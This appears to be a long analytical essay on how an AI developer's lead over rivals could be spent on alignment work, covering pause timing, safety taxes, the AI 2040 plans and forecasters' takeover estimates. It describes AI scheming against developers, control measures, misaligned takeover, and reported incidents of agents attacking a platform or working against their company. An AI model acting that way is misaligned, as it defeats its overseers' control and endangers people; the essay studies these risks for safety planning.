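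News during a stop can change how long it should last. The leader that expects 8 extra points of risk if it is overtaken plans to stop for almost six months. Suppose that after one month the follower releases a model that rules out a twelve-month lead, leaving three and six months equally likely. The planned stop would now be overtaken half the time and would reduce risk by only 4 points on average. Resuming before the third month would reduce it by 5, so the leader should do that. If the news instead rules out a three-month lead, the planned stop is safe and reduces risk by the full 8 points. The leader that expects 12 extra points should then also stop for almost six months, twice as long as it had planned.

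A leader that could always see its follower's position would resume just before the follower caught up. Its average reduction would be 7.7 points, and it would never be overtaken. Late news would help much less. Suppose the follower releases its model two months after catching up, and the leader learns only then that it has caught up. If the lead was three months, the leader would find out in month five, after two months behind. The leader that expects 12 extra points would then do best to resume before month three, just as it would with no news. Late news about the follower's weaker models could still help, because it would show how fast the follower was approaching.

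### Ways to learn a rival's position

Companies already collect rumors about one another, and Buck and Anders think some companies are good at it. But they expect rumors to become scarce when AI starts to speed up research dramatically, which is when a leader would need them most. States can also use spies, but the Bitterfeld case shows that good information is not enough if analysts trust a wrong assumption more. Steury suggests that the analysts in that case, mostly scientists, may have been unused to working with reports from secret sources. None of the office's roughly 80 formal estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, so it may also have paid the subject too little attention.

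Compute tracking would estimate a rival's computing power from chip sales, electricity use and images of data centers, but it would not show how the rival uses that power. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what share of their internal AI use goes to internal models. A sudden rise in that share could show that a company was automating its research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn that publishing the figure might lead competitors to speed up too, and suggest giving the sensitive details to auditors or regulators.

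Regulators already receive some information of this kind. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The coverage has gaps, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), partly because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear. The summaries also go to the state, so a leader can't use them to learn how close its rival is.

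Outside evaluators could help more directly. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company will let outsiders examine its unreleased models. But METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work is separate from the permanent outside evaluators the company has promised. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that such evaluators could make it easier for rivals to slow down together, because a company that broke the agreement would have less time to race ahead before its rivals noticed.

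An evaluator with access to both companies could answer a single question, such as whether the follower is within three months of the leader, without revealing how either company trains its models. In the example, the leader that expects 12 extra points would stop for just under three months if the answer was yes and just under six if it was no. Its average reduction would rise from 5 points to 7, compared with 7.7 if it had complete knowledge.

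Two states could agree to inspect each other's data centers. Inspectors can count chips and check power use, but they could miss a trained model, because it is a set of files that a state could keep somewhere else. Inspections could also shorten a slowdown if they showed the leader that its follower was close. To be useful, inspections would have to cover what the computers were running and continue throughout the slowdown, which would require far more trust than a single visit.

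People who supply estimates may have reasons to make a rival look closer than it is. A company can cite a close rival when it asks investors for money or argues against regulation, and a team that doesn't want to stop its research can make the same argument internally. Intelligence agencies may also find it safer to overestimate a rival. The CIA's failure to predict the Soviet bomb was the most prominent specific complaint against its estimates office, which closed in late 1950. If a leader with a twelve-month lead believes exaggerated warnings and plans for three months, it gives up half of the 10 points it could have gained in the example.

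## How does a lead turn into time for alignment work?

If the leader stops capability work completely, it can work on alignment until the follower catches up. Slowing down instead gives it more time, but it keeps building more capable systems in the meantime.

Capability can be measured in months of progress at the normal pace. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction f of normal speed, while the follower keeps to normal speed. The follower gains 1 − f months of progress on the leader each month, so it catches up after L / (1 − f) months. A six-month lead lasts six months if the leader stops completely, twelve months if it continues at half speed, and thirty months at four-fifths speed.

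With a six-month lead, the leader gets the same delay from running at four-fifths speed for thirty months as from stopping for six. It makes 24 months of normal progress in those thirty months, so it arrives six months later than it would have at full speed. At half speed, it makes six months of progress in twelve, which is also a six-month delay. As long as the follower moves at normal speed, a lead of L months allows L months of delay, however the leader spreads them out.

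The leader chooses which systems get the extra time. Stopping completely gives one system all six months, which makes sense if the leader has to make that system trustworthy enough for a handoff. Slowing to four-fifths speed gives every system built over the next two years' worth of progress a quarter more time than usual, which suits problems that change with each new model. The leader can also combine the two, since each month at speed f uses up 1 − f months of lead. For example, four months at three-quarters speed uses one month of a six-month lead, and a four-month stop uses four more, which leaves one month.

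### When AI speeds up the research

If AI systems speed up the follower's research to g times the normal pace, the follower catches up after L / (g − f) months, or never if g is no larger than f. The table assumes an initial gap of six months of normal progress.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Months until the follower draws level | Leader's progress by then, in months at the normal pace |
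|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 30 | 24 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 24 |

If the follower moves five times as fast as normal, the leader can stop completely for a little over five weeks before the follower catches up. Even if the leader keeps working at its old pace, it has only six and a half weeks.

The same amount of alignment work can fit into less calendar time if AI also speeds up alignment research. If the research goes five times as fast, 1.2 months yield six months' worth of work, but if it goes only two and a half times as fast, they yield three months' worth. People still need as long as before to read the results, argue about them and decide whether to trust a system, and 1.2 months is very little time for that.

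A second example shows when a follower would be that fast. A leader is six months ahead when its newest system makes its research five times as fast. Over the next two months, it makes ten months of normal progress while the follower makes two. The leader then stops, 14 months of normal progress ahead. If the follower never gets comparable AI, it needs 14 months to catch up. If it gets such AI the day the leader stops, it needs 2.8 months. If it gets the same speed-up once its own systems reach the level where the leader got it, it needs four more months at the old pace and two at the fast pace, for a total of six months, the same as the leader's original lead.

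The last case seems the best default for two companies with similar resources. The follower goes through the same stages six months later, so the lead stays at six months even though the capability gap grows. A leader that looked only at the capability gap would think it had 14 months.

The lead would last longer if the follower had far fewer chips, because the follower could then run fewer copies of its AI researchers and fewer experiments. The lead would shrink if the follower could rent or steal the leader's AI before building anything as good. A company that sells its best models to everyone gives its rivals some of the same speed-up. Among American companies, I expect the speed-ups to come at nearly the same time, since OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level. A gap that keeps widening is more plausible if the follower can't buy enough chips.

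The faster algorithms improve, the less time a chip shortage could hold a rival back. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match the leader's performance. A rival with a hundredth would need about four and a half years.

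The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the rival with a tenth of the computing power could need 17 to 47 months. Carlsmith's example also holds the rival's computing power constant. If the rival doubled it every year, it would need about 16 months. As Carlsmith notes, a pause that left fewer people and chips for capability research would probably slow algorithmic progress, while automated research could speed it up.

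### Leaks, theft and copying

The formulas treat the follower's speed as independent of the leader's, but a follower can't copy work the leader hasn't done yet. Suppose a follower makes three-quarters of its progress by copying the leader and a quarter through its own research. When the leader stops, the follower can still copy the leader's last six months of work, so it may catch up on schedule. After that, it has nothing left to copy and continues at a quarter of its old speed.

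From then on, the leader could also move at a quarter of normal speed without falling behind. In a year it would make three months of progress, a delay of nine months that wouldn't shrink its lead. This is the only case in which a leader can get more delay than its lead alone would allow.

The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040: Plan A*, the essay by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others, applies this to China. If American companies coordinate with each other but protect their secrets badly, and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, an early slowdown barely shrinks the American lead. In that case, American companies should perhaps go only as fast as China would on its own.

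Nobody knows how much of Chinese progress depends on copying, and a leader that slows down because it overestimates that share will see its lead shrink. If the follower's own research supplies three-quarters of its progress, not the quarter the leader assumed, a leader moving at a quarter of normal speed loses half a month of lead every month, even before counting what the follower copies, and a six-month lead is gone within a year.

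Poor security still hurts the leader on the whole. The leader gives up less by slowing down, but that is because its lead is already shorter. A follower that steals a trained model can also use it to speed up its own research, so in the formula L falls to zero while g rises. Stolen training methods do less damage, since the follower still has to use them to build a model.

A slowdown can also cause leaks. Carlsmith considers an international agreement under which a country must show an outside body that its next system is safe before building it. The evidence could reveal how the country trains its models, and the body's staff from rival countries could pass that information to secret projects at home. Those projects would then advance faster, so other countries could not pause for as long. Sharing the results of alignment research carries a similar risk, though Carlsmith thinks it is easier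 to manage.

### How much delay the safety work needs

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith uses a simple model to explain what the delay is for. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its safety range goes up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, capability restraint holds the frontier back, and the developer uses risk evaluation to find out where both are.

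Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp to melt the slime and a weak flashlight to find it. They also need the patience to stand still until the way is clear.

To combine the model with the earlier arithmetic, suppose safety research extends the range at half the normal pace of capability research. If the leader's frontier has just reached the edge of its range, the leader can't safely go faster than half speed. With a six-month lead, it can keep this up for twelve months before the follower draws level. If the leader is already three months of progress past the edge, it has to stop for six months while the range catches up, which uses the whole lead.

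The leader still has to slow down if AI speeds up safety and capability research equally. If both become five times as fast, the leader has to go at half its possible speed, as before, to stay within the range. To reduce the delay it needs, the leader has to put more of its AI into safety research or make that AI better at it.

Carlsmith calls this a toy model. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and each developer has its own frontier and range. The differences between developers matter most for a leader deciding how to use its time, because a follower with a shorter safety range could cause a catastrophe with a system that the leader could have built safely.

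The amount of safety work a developer needs to do can also change as its systems improve. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt plots the total safety investment a technology requires against the total invested in its capability so far, both measured in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the ratio of the two.

Cotton-Barratt calls some problems once-and-done. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could apply them to every noisy signal with trivial effort. Other problems are ongoing, like computer security, where every new layer of software gives attackers something new to try. Many problems are a mixture, requiring one large effort and then a smaller permanent one. He therefore expects the tax to typically rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level.

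A rising tax can use up a lead quickly. Suppose a developer has put 1,000 researcher-months into capability and 100 into safety, a tax of 10 percent. Its next 200 researcher-months of capability work bring it to a level that requires a tax of 30 percent. Total safety work must then reach 360 researcher-months, so the developer needs 260 more. With a staff of 100, it takes 4.6 months to do both the capability and the safety work. A follower with the same staff that ignores safety can make the same capability advance in two months, so the leader loses 2.6 months of its lead.

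The size of the tax also depends on how much risk a developer accepts. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk and thinks the curves for AI may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. In that case, a leader can't use the amount of work it has done to judge how much risk is left.

A leader may not have to accept the safety tax on everything its systems do. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes saving slow, expensive and very safe AI agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If such an agent cost ten times as much as an ordinary one and did 1 percent of the tasks, the total cost would rise by 9 percent. Picking those tasks is the weak point. For a company automating its own research, the dangerous tasks include writing the code and training data for the next model, and those could make up much more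 than 1 percent of the work.

Making a system safe can also reduce its capability instead of taking time. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses the title's term for this loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, can lower a model's scores on tests of reasoning. Lost capability also shortens a lead, and a loss of 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to losing nearly two months.

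### The case for stopping late

The strongest reason to save a lead for late in AI development is that alignment research depends on capable AI, both to study and to help do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* before making their own case against racing. If the argument is right, slowing capability work early also slows alignment work, so the leader gains less alignment progress than the length of the delay implies.

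The *AI 2040* roadmap, which Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen describe as a very rough draft, uses this reasoning to pick a stopping point. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a coauthor of the essay explains that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the essay does. The roadmap follows a scheme from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In that scheme, strong international cooperation provides ten years in Plan A, the US government secures one to three years in Plan B, and the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months in Plan C. The roadmap is for Plan C, but it widens the range to one to twelve months and assumes the company is willing to make large sacrifices for safety.

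Greenblatt and Larsen divide the process into four phases. The first is preparation, which lasts until AI roughly triples the pace of AI research labor or can do nearly all the work of an experienced research engineer. In the second, systems are capable enough that the company has to worry about scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals and works against its developers. The company gets as much safety work as it can out of these systems while keeping them under AI control, which means monitoring and restrictions designed to prevent serious harm even if a system is scheming. The third phase is the pause, when the company uses most of its lead, and the fourth begins with the handoff.

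The company pauses when its systems first become capable enough for a handoff. At that point, they could take over both AI research and safety research if they were also aligned, perhaps after some training in narrow skills. The company uses the pause to make them trustworthy.

If the company stopped earlier, it would have weaker AI researchers and less relevant systems to study. If it stopped later, its systems would be more dangerous, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that they would produce much more usable research. People would still have to understand the work before relying on it, so the faster systems would have to wait for them. The argument also holds only if the risk before the threshold is fairly low, which depends on control measures that nobody has tried on systems that capable.

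They list several reasons to go past the threshold without a handoff. The company might have very reliable ways to rule out scheming, or control measures might work so well that stronger systems could safely speed up the research. It might need stronger systems for a different plan, such as emulating human brains. If the company refuses to stop, its safety team may have to do its work on whatever the company builds.

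A leader could also stop for good and let others overtake it. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race and distinguishes it from burning a lead. The company could put all its resources into safety research and give away the results, and its sacrifice would show governments that it took the danger seriously. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse and competitors might not apply the results properly.

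### The case for slowing down earlier

The roadmap also gives reasons to slow down before the threshold. If control measures would fail on systems that capable, the company could stop at the most capable system it can still control. But under Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen would rather accept some of that risk than lose time to prepare the handoff. A company with a large lead doesn't face this choice, because it can pause early and still have enough time later. If rivals depend on leaks, slowing down early also uses up little of the lead.

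A leader that plans to stop late could find it hard to stop on time. Larsen's 80 percent interval for the research speed-up at the threshold runs from 5 to 100 times, and he is quite unsure even of that. A company that noticed a week late that it had crossed the threshold would be almost two years of normal progress past it at 100 times, and about a month past it at five times. A company that slows down as it approaches the threshold has more time to test each system and is less likely to overshoot. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to push capabilities past the relevant thresholds too quickly.

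Carlsmith adds that pausing at a later stage could be more dangerous. If AI gives more people the ability to make biological weapons and defenses don't improve as fast, everyone would face a higher background risk for as long as the pause lasts. He prefers restraint in stages, with a safety standard for each new level of capability. Developers could relax the standards if less careful rivals were about to catch up. He thinks it misleading to imagine one pause in which researchers solve the problem, followed by a return to racing.

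A leading company can divide its lead as it likes among stops at several stages, but a short lead leaves little time for each. A company two months ahead that stopped for two weeks at each of three stages would have two weeks left. With a lead that short, I think the case for a single late stop is stronger, provided the company can recognize the threshold for stopping when it reaches it.

### What to keep in reserve

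Greenblatt and Larsen would use only part of the lead for the pause, because the AI systems still need time after the handoff to build more capable successors without losing control of them. A less careful follower may also be close behind, and staying ahead of it, or slowing it down through a deal, regulation or sabotage, takes time too.

The size of the reserve depends on the safety tax after the handoff. Suppose the leader and the follower would each take ten months at full speed to get from the handoff to superintelligence. If safety adds 20 percent to the leader's time, the leader needs a reserve of two months to finish first, so a six-month lead leaves four months for the pause. If safety adds 50 percent, the leader needs a reserve of five months and can pause for only one.

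Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax for AI probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which would be after the handoff in the roadmap. If he is right, a company that uses nearly all its lead to make the first handoff safe could have too little time left for the later systems, which would need the most work.

A longer pause may still be worth it if it shortens the later work. Moving a month from the reserve to the pause leaves the leader no worse off in the race if the extra research saves at least a month after the handoff. If the research produced an alignment method that took almost no extra time or resources to use, the leader could also give it to its competitors, who would have little reason to refuse it. The leader would then need a much smaller reserve, because it would matter less who finished first.

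## What do forecasters think a lead of months or a few years would buy?

Forecasters can offer only informed guesses about how much risk the alignment work done during a lead would remove, because nobody can measure it in advance. The most detailed guesses accompany *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, also estimated how well that plan and its main alternatives would work in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*.

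### Lifland's estimates

The table shows Lifland's estimates as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* by Hamamoto (2026), a business consultant. Lifland assumes that an attempt at each plan begins in early 2029. He measures takeoff from when AI can automate coding to when it could take over if it tried. Each figure is his median across better and worse ways of carrying out the plan.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
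|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed (Plan D) | about 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead (Plan C) | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| Domestic regulation slows American companies (Plan C+) | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| Sabotage of Chinese projects widens the lead (Plan B) | about 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% |
| Verified international slowdown (Plan A) | about 6 years | 72% | 42% |

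In the race scenario, companies devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety and otherwise go almost as fast as they can. In another scenario, a company uses its lead to slow down for at least a month, although no regulation requires it. In a third, domestic regulation and supporting measures such as export controls produce a slowdown of at least two months. Under the sabotage plan, the United States attacks Chinese projects and uses the extra lead for safety. The verified slowdown combines an international deal with almost complete openness about AI research.

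"Burn the lead" has referred to two of these plans. In *AI 2040* it means the company-led slowdown. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post on the project's blog, Marsh used it for the sabotage plan, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on automated alignment research. A claim about burning the lead can therefore refer to about a month of extra time or to more than a year.

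Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that the verified slowdown is substantially better than all the other plans in the table.

### Why the first month adds so much

A company that spends part of its lead gets about five more weeks of takeoff than it would in the race, and its chance of avoiding takeover rises by 15 percentage points. Lifland expects six extra months to raise the chance from 25 to only 45 percent, whereas it would reach 100 percent if time alone produced the 15-point gain and every further week added as much. Rounding could explain some of this difference, since "about 1 year" and "about 1.1 years" could be as much as ten weeks apart. Even with a ten-week gap, the first weeks would add far more than the following months.

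A likelier explanation is that the company also puts more effort into safety. In *AI 2040*'s chapter on the company-led slowdown, companies tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. Safety research is guaranteed only 1 percent in the race. Suppose a company goes from spending 1 percent for a year to spending 20 percent for 1.1 years. Its safety research would get 22 times as much computing power, compared with 20 times as much without the extra five weeks.

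The authors' later proposals also focus on how companies use their computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested several options for American regulation, according to Hamamoto. One would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, to safety work that outsiders can examine. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that, by some estimates, the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development. He argued that cutting that share to about 10 percent would slow the race considerably and free computing power for safety research and other uses.

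The timing of the extra weeks could matter too. In *AI 2040*'s account of a race, AI speeds up AI software research to 25 times today's pace by mid-2030, so a month of research achieves as much as about two years would today. If alignment research sped up even a quarter as much, five weeks late in the takeoff would be worth more than half a year of work at today's pace.

The leading companies also differ between the two plans. Marsh describes the leader in the race as unconcerned about alignment, with a handful of employees working on it, while the leaders in the company-led plan are somewhat concerned. A company willing to give up a month of its lead would probably also take a bad test result more seriously and give its safety staff more authority. Lifland's 15 points may include the benefit of having such a company in the lead.

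These explanations favor different policies. If most of the gain comes from effort, a company could get much of it by moving resources to safety, though its capability research would slow somewhat. If most of it comes from having a careful leader, a regulator that forced a reluctant company to stop for five weeks would gain much less than 15 points. Lifland's figures can't separate these effects, because time, effort and the leader's attitude all change at once.

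### What the additional years add

The table shows much smaller gains from the next stretch of time. Domestic regulation adds almost five months to the company-led slowdown and raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 5 percentage points. Sabotage adds another six to eighteen months and another 5 points. The verified slowdown adds three to four years and 22 points, or 5 to 7 points a year.

The last step, to a verified slowdown, looks more valuable when measured as a share of the remaining risk. Going from the race to the company-led slowdown lowers the risk of takeover from 75 to 60 percent, a reduction of one-fifth. Domestic regulation and sabotage each remove less than a tenth of the remaining risk. The verified slowdown lowers it from 50 to 28 percent, a reduction of more than two-fifths. Marsh had expected a verified deal to cut the risk by at least half compared with sabotage, but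 he also counted takeovers by people.

As with the first month, time is only part of the difference. Lifland estimates that safety work in the race would use 200 researcher-years and 500,000 H100-years, where an H100-year is the work one of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a year. Under the verified slowdown, he expects it to use a million researcher-years and 100 billion H100-years. The takeoff is six times as long, but safety work gets 5,000 times as many researcher-years and 200,000 times as much computation.

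Much of the extra computing power comes from growth in the world's supply of chips, which in the scenario rises from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s around 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. A company that stopped for six years, with the staff and chips it had at the start, would have far fewer resources than Lifland assumes for the international plan. His 72 percent is therefore a poor guide to what six years of one company's work would achieve.

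Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that, because the supply of chips keeps growing, a collapse of the deal could start a much faster takeoff than the one the deal was meant to prevent. By Forethought's account, computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes the takeoff about five times as fast. On these figures, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

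To discourage either country from breaking the deal, the authors propose that the United States and China build new data centers in countries where the other side could easily destroy them, such as Mongolia for American centers and Canada for Chinese ones. A country that broke the deal would then expect to lose much of its computing power. The size of the last step in Lifland's table depends on whether that threat would work, which is more a question about governments and armies than about alignment research.

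Lifland gives sabotage a 5-point better chance than domestic regulation of avoiding misaligned takeover, but gives both a 25 percent chance of a great future. This means that exactly half of the outcomes in which sabotage avoids takeover are great, compared with a little over half for domestic regulation. A likely reason is that, as Marsh argues, sabotage raises the risk of war and concentrates power. If so, the additional months make AI safer without improving the outcome overall.

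### A curve of success against lead spent

Lifland's estimates also suggest how much time the alignment problem might need. Assuming that any case that turns out well under a shorter plan would also turn out well under a longer one, 25 out of 100 cases would avoid takeover even in a race. Another 15 would avoid it if a company used up part of its lead, 10 more if there were domestic regulation or sabotage, and 22 more only if there were a verified international slowdown. The remaining 28 would end in takeover under every plan.

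By this reading, a lead of months makes a difference in 15 to 20 cases out of 100. In the others, it is either unnecessary or not enough.

It also shows that a company can rule out the 40 easiest cases if it spends a month on alignment and finds the problem still unsolved. Of the remaining 60, domestic regulation or sabotage would be enough in only 10, so a further year or two would have about a one-in-six chance of being enough. A verified slowdown would be enough in 32, slightly more than half. The company would then have much more reason to seek an international deal than to widen its own lead by a few months.

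The assumption behind this reading is generous to longer plans, since sabotage could start a war when a race would have ended well, and a deal could collapse. The curve also leaves out an indefinite halt, which would provide the most time. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a halt but predicts that it would break down eventually, perhaps within a decade, and suggests that alignment researchers would have less to work with while capabilities stood still.

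A leader can also adjust its position on the curve over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable response to the scenario, argues that the pace of development should change as evidence arrives about how hard alignment is. A company that found its methods working on each new system could reasonably use less of its lead than it had planned.

### Two stories about a short slowdown

In the company-led plan of *AI 2040*, the American president spends a year talking to company leaders, China and other governments. The talks fail over verification because the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers. Just before full automation of AI research, the leading American company reluctantly pauses. Its competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the company soon resumes. *AI 2040* calls this plan better than a race but still bad.

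They then refer readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same organization's April 2025 forecast. In that story, AI automates AI research in 2027, and the leading company finds that its newest system is working against it. The company shuts the system down, returns to weaker models, and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. It loses part of its lead but can now discover problems that the abandoned system could have hidden.

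The ending works because the company gets its warning while it can still shut the system down, acts on the warning despite the race, and then finds that the new models are aligned. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares this hard reset to a Hail Mary pass. He thinks the authors made the story end well to show that success was possible in theory. The ending therefore illustrates how a short slowdown could succeed, without implying that it usually would.

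### The authors' disagreement

*AI 2040* gives each of its six authors' rough estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover under the company-led plan. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20. Lifland's 50 percent is 10 points lower than the risk his own table implies. He may have had different versions of the plan in mind for the two figures, but the difference is as large as the entire gain he expects from replacing a company-led slowdown with sabotage.

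The authors are almost as divided about the race, where Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 10 percent and Greenblatt puts it at 55 percent. Their estimates for the verified slowdown range only from 70 to 81 percent.

Judging by these figures, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt expect a similar benefit from a company using its lead for alignment work. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 10 to 30 percent, and Greenblatt's from 55 to 80. They differ much more about what a longer slowdown would add. The verified slowdown adds at least another 40 points to Kokotajlo's estimate but hardly anything to Greenblatt's, because his estimate for the company-led plan is already near the top of the range for the verified one.

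This comparison is rough because the estimates for the company-led plan come from the scenario, the others come from the supplement, and the assumptions differ somewhat. Greenblatt has other reasons to prefer a verified slowdown. The authors worry that a race would lead to war or let a chief executive or president become a dictator. According to Zvi, Greenblatt called Plan A the best plan anyone had written up and thought even a partial version would help.

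Greenblatt and Larsen wrote the alignment roadmap together, so they probably agree on much of what a company should do with its time, but they disagree about how likely the plan is to work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes their judgment that misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a responsible company follows the plan. That judgment is closer to Larsen's 70 percent than to Greenblatt's 20 percent.

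Some of the disagreement probably comes from different expectations about the AI systems. Someone who expects most systems at the handoff threshold to be scheming will doubt that a few months is enough to find and fix the problem, while someone who expects scheming to be rare or easy to detect will see that time as a useful final check.

The forecasters may also disagree about what happens after the handoff. If alignment still takes a lot of resources, the roadmap predicts that competitors won't adopt it and will very probably end up with AI that nobody controls. A forecaster who expects alignment to eventually take few resources can be much more hopeful.

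Moderate differences at each stage can produce a large difference in the final estimate. Suppose success requires a trustworthy system at the handoff, aligned successors, and no disaster caused by a competitor. Someone who gives each of these a 93 percent chance gets 80 percent overall, close to Greenblatt's estimate, while someone who gives each a 67 percent chance gets 30 percent, close to Larsen's and Kokotajlo's.

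The authors may also imagine different companies. *AI 2040* warns that safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own results. The roadmap describes a responsible company, but Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. An estimate for a company that follows the roadmap should be much higher than one for a company that merely stops for a month. Recent events may also affect how forecasters expect companies to behave. The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* treats the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a real-world loss of control.

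Even the most optimistic estimate leaves a great deal of risk. Buck Shlegeris gave a 2023 talk published as *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*. He later admitted that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover is. The number had felt low because his own estimate used to be much higher and he often argued with people who were more pessimistic. He doubted that plans like the one in his talk could be robust enough to meet the safety standards some of his colleagues had in mind. Greenblatt's 20 percent for the company-led plan is at the top of Shlegeris's range.

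### How much weight the estimates deserve

All these estimates come from six people who worked on one project and share most of its assumptions. They expect AI to automate AI research within years, think this could lead to superintelligence soon afterward, and consider misaligned takeover a serious danger. They had also discussed the plans together for about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasters.

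Their forecasting records count in their favor. Greenblatt ranked second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI forecasting, as Zvi notes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI progress had been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. But those forecasts were about events that people could check within a year or two. A forecaster gets no such feedback on the chance that a month of alignment work prevents a takeover. At most one of the plans will happen, and a single good or bad outcome would be weak evidence of whether its chance had been 40 or 70 percent.

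The starting date could also be wrong. Lifland assumed in his estimates that each plan would begin in early 2029, but Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that there was about an even chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, a government that waited until 2029 would start its plan in the middle of the takeoff, with less time to negotiate and less of a lead to use.

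The authors think the better plans are unlikely to happen. Five of them gave estimates, and all five considered the race the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent. They gave the verified slowdown 3 to 15 percent. Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices" in the story. That is a reason to doubt the story, though it matters less for Lifland's table, because his medians include poor versions of each plan.

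The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that *AI 2040* seemed so implausible to him that he wasn't sure where to start. He believes that people are deeply divided over whether superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and he thinks it would not be. Joshua Saxe compared the scenario to earlier warnings that AI would eliminate radiologists' jobs, which did not happen as predicted. If these critics are right, the chance of takeover is small even in a race, and a company gains little by giving up its lead to prevent one.

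Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favors halting the development of superintelligence, also expects little from a short delay, for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks people who work with AI systems on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He believes the honest conclusion is likely to be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he expects people to push ahead anyway. He sees some hope in a long slowdown because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop development altogether.

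Lee's estimate of the chance of success would therefore stay high however much of the lead was spent, and Soares's would stay low, at least until the time was long enough to change governments' minds. A lead of months is worth most to people whose views fall between theirs, who think alignment would fail in a race but could succeed with a little more work.

Others doubt that anyone knows enough to choose between these views. Andy Masley, an early reviewer of the scenario, says he has no idea how hard alignment is or how advanced AI would affect the economy. Once he accepted the assumptions, he found it surprisingly hard to fault the conclusions. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thought one of the results, economic growth of 50 percent in a single year, was close to fantasy. His criticism doesn't directly affect the estimates of takeover risk, but the large amount of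 safety research in the verified slowdown depends on growth in chips, which is part of the same projection of explosive economic growth.

A survey of a larger and more varied group could show how much of the curve is peculiar to these authors. Researchers could ask each expert for the chance of avoiding takeover if the leader spent zero, one or six months of lead, or two or ten years. To separate the effects that Lifland's table combines, they would have to hold the leader's staff, computing power and attitude constant, then ask again with a larger share of resources for safety. They should also include people like Lee and Soares, since surveying only experts who expect short delays to help would exaggerate how common that view is.

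## How long would a safe slowdown before superintelligence need to last?

Published proposals for how long a slowdown should last range from a year or two to no fixed period at all. Some measure delay, meaning how much later superintelligence arrives than it would have otherwise, while others measure how long developers should stay at one level of capability before going further. Nobody has a complete list of the research that remains, so none of the figures comes from adding it up.

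### A year or two

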